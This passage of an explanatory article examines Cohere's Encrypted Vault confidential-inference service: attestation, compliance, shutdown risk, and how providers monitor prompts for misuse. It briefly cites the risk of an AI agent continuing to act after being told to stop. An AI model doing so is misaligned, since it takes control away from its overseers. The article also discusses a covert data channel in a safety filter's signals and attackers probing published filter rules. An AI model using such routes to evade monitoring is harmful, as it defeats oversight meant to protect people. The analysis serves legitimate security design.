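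Attestation can't block such an order, but it makes the order harder to carry out in secret. Even under a gag order, Cohere would have to publish a policy for the new software before the bank's proxy would accept it, though it could describe the release as routine maintenance. An Encrypted Vault therefore protects well against demands for old prompts, but it protects well against demands for future prompts only if someone independent reviews each release.

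### What attestation adds to compliance

Regulated companies have to show that they protect data, and a provider's assurance is weak evidence of that. Cohere says attestation gives these companies proof of the environment that handled their data. It maps the vault's features to GDPR (the European Union's data protection law), HIPAA (the US law on health information) and SOC 2 (a standard for auditing service companies), but warns that this is "not legal advice".

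Under GDPR, a company must take appropriate security measures and be able to demonstrate them. A record showing that the proxy checked the machine before each session would help the company do both. The record would be more persuasive on the Intel route because a regulator can verify the signature independently.

Most of GDPR concerns things that even a perfect attestation report wouldn't help with. For example, a German bank that uses a vault to decide on loans needs a legal basis for processing borrowers' data, a contract with Cohere covering that processing, and a lawful way to send the data to the United States. It also has to answer borrowers who ask what data it holds about them. If the model makes the decision with no meaningful human involvement, GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions also apply.

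Under HIPAA, a cloud company that stores patient records for a hospital is normally a "business associate" and must sign a special agreement with the hospital. The US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing says this is true even if the records are encrypted and the company has no key. Cohere's inability to read prompts is therefore unlikely to excuse it from signing. Cohere's compliance page doesn't mention such an agreement, so a hospital should ask for one before sending anything.

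A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls, including those for hiring staff and responding to incidents, worked over a period of months, while attestation identifies the software on a machine. Cohere offers customers its SOC 2 Type II report on request, and the bank should check whether it covers Encrypted Vaults.

### The service can still stop

None of this guarantees that the vault will be there tomorrow, because the operator can still turn off the machine.

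On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suddenly disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to comply with a US export-control order. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the order covered all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

After the shutdown, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, described a "huge number" of inquiries from companies that wanted to diversify, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. BetaKit noted that Cohere offers customers control by letting them deploy on their own premises. An Encrypted Vault doesn't provide that kind of control. It currently runs only in the United States, so a similar order could reach it through Cohere or the cloud provider.

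Unlike Fable's customers, the bank uses an open model, so it could download gpt-oss-20b and keep a server ready to run it. The bank would have to pay for GPUs and staff, which Model Vault is meant to make unnecessary, but a small backup could keep urgent loan decisions moving.

### Why providers want to see prompts

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what a provider can miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an honest security engineer, but together they might be preparation for an attack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that an AI agent may keep acting after someone has told it to stop, a risk that doesn't depend on a malicious user.

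Logs are also useful after something has gone wrong. The security consultant John Strand told Global Security Mag that logging is "a fundamental part of security", and compared the complaints to early fears about cloud computing. He said companies that can't accept it should run open models themselves. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape disagreed. He compared a provider holding customer data to someone looking after another person's property, who must use it only for the agreed purpose.

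Both arguments have some force, and the right balance depends on the model. A frontier model can give an attacker abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, so monitoring it may prevent harm. But anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and use it unobserved, so reading the bank's prompts would do little to stop a determined attacker.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both looked for ways to monitor without keeping readable logs themselves, Anthropic through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI through Private Safety Processing. The table is based on an Anthropic customer who chooses every privacy option.

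| System | Where the prompts are kept | Who or what checks them | What the provider's staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for its newest models | With Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Automated systems, with human review possible | Potentially the contents |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Anthropic's automated systems, then the customer's staff | No contents; alerts go to the customer |
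| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | OpenAI's automated systems | The category and severity of an alert |
| Cohere's Encrypted Vault | Nowhere, by default | Nobody at Cohere | The model name, timing and volume |

OpenAI makes an exception to zero retention for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review. As of 23 November, it also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a model from particular customers after written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read prompts that its automated systems have flagged.

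These systems reduce how many people see the prompts, but the provider's software still has to read them. Unless that software runs in an attested TEE, the customer has to trust what the provider says about what else the software does.

### How Cohere polices an Encrypted Vault

Cohere monitors usage on its shared platform much as its competitors do. Its *Enterprise Data Commitments*, last updated in December 2025, say it logs prompts and responses and deletes them after 30 days, with some exceptions. If Cohere detects possible misuse, its safety and security teams may read them.

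Cohere writes that it can't monitor for misuse "in the same way" under zero data retention, so it offers the setting only to enterprise customers who make additional commitments about how they use the service. That policy predates Model Vault and doesn't mention it, but an Encrypted Vault makes monitoring harder still. Nothing outside the TEE can check the prompts, whereas on the shared platform Cohere could still check each one automatically as it passed through.

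Cohere hasn't published a separate enforcement policy for Encrypted Vaults. It most likely relies on knowing who its customers are, on the promises in their contracts, and on signs such as an unexplained jump in traffic. It could suspend a vault after a complaint. These measures work better with a bank than with an anonymous user with a credit card, because a bank has a reputation to protect and answers to a regulator.

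They would not work as well against a thief. Someone with a stolen key to the bank's vault could use its model to write fraudulent emails. Cohere would see only more requests for gpt-oss-20b, and the bank might not see them at all if the thief used a separate copy of the proxy. The bank should restrict which network addresses can reach the vault, if Cohere allows it, and compare its own request count with Cohere's usage figures.

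Customer support becomes harder too. If the model starts giving garbled answers about certain loan files, Cohere's engineers can't open the failed requests. The bank has to either reproduce the fault with invented data or send Cohere a real example. It therefore needs to keep its own logs and protect them.

### A safety filter inside the TEE

A filter running inside the TEE could check prompts without showing them to Cohere's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for designing a system like the vault. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic later introduced the 30-day rule. The paper doesn't discuss misuse filters, but one of its principles seems to exclude them by requiring that the program inside the TEE do nothing with a customer's data "that is not absolutely required for inference".

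A safety filter that refuses dangerous requests and reports nothing outside the TEE is consistent with the principle's purpose, which is to stop data leaking out. Customers could inspect the filter's code along with the rest of the code. A strict reading of the principle would still forbid the filter, because a model can answer without one.

Such a filter can't alert anyone to a pattern of attempts, because it sends out no signal. Suppose it sent one with each request, giving one of eight categories and one of four severity levels. That makes 32 possible signals, or 5 bits of information per request. If the loan officer asked 40 questions in a morning, the filter could send out at most 200 bits, or 25 bytes, about enough to spell out "The loan meets our rules". A filter that reported accurately would reveal far less, since nearly all its signals would be the same.

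Who chooses what triggers the signal matters more than the signal's size. If Cohere could change the filter's rules without changing the vault's measurements, it could add a rule that flags any prompt mentioning a particular company, or a court could order it to add one. The measurements would therefore have to cover the rules, and the bank's auditor would have to read the rules.

Publishing the filter's rules helps attackers find wording that gets past them. The rules also need frequent updates as attackers adapt, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed TEE program to need few changes. Each update would require another review or leave the bank trusting Cohere again.

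To detect Houze's two-conversation attack, the vault would also have to keep earlier prompts, perhaps encrypted in the bank's own storage with a key that only the approved software could use. This would end the policy of keeping nothing. Investigators could then request the stored prompts, though only from the bank, and thieves could try to steal them.

OpenAI may be the first to test this combination at scale. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that on 25 November the company announced a pilot of Private Inference, which processes prompts in attested hardware. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

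Cohere could start with the simpler version, a filter that refuses dangerous requests and sends nothing out. That would probably be enough for the small open models it currently offers. If it brings much more capable models to Encrypted Vaults, it will face the same choice Anthropic did in June, but it won't be able to read the logs.
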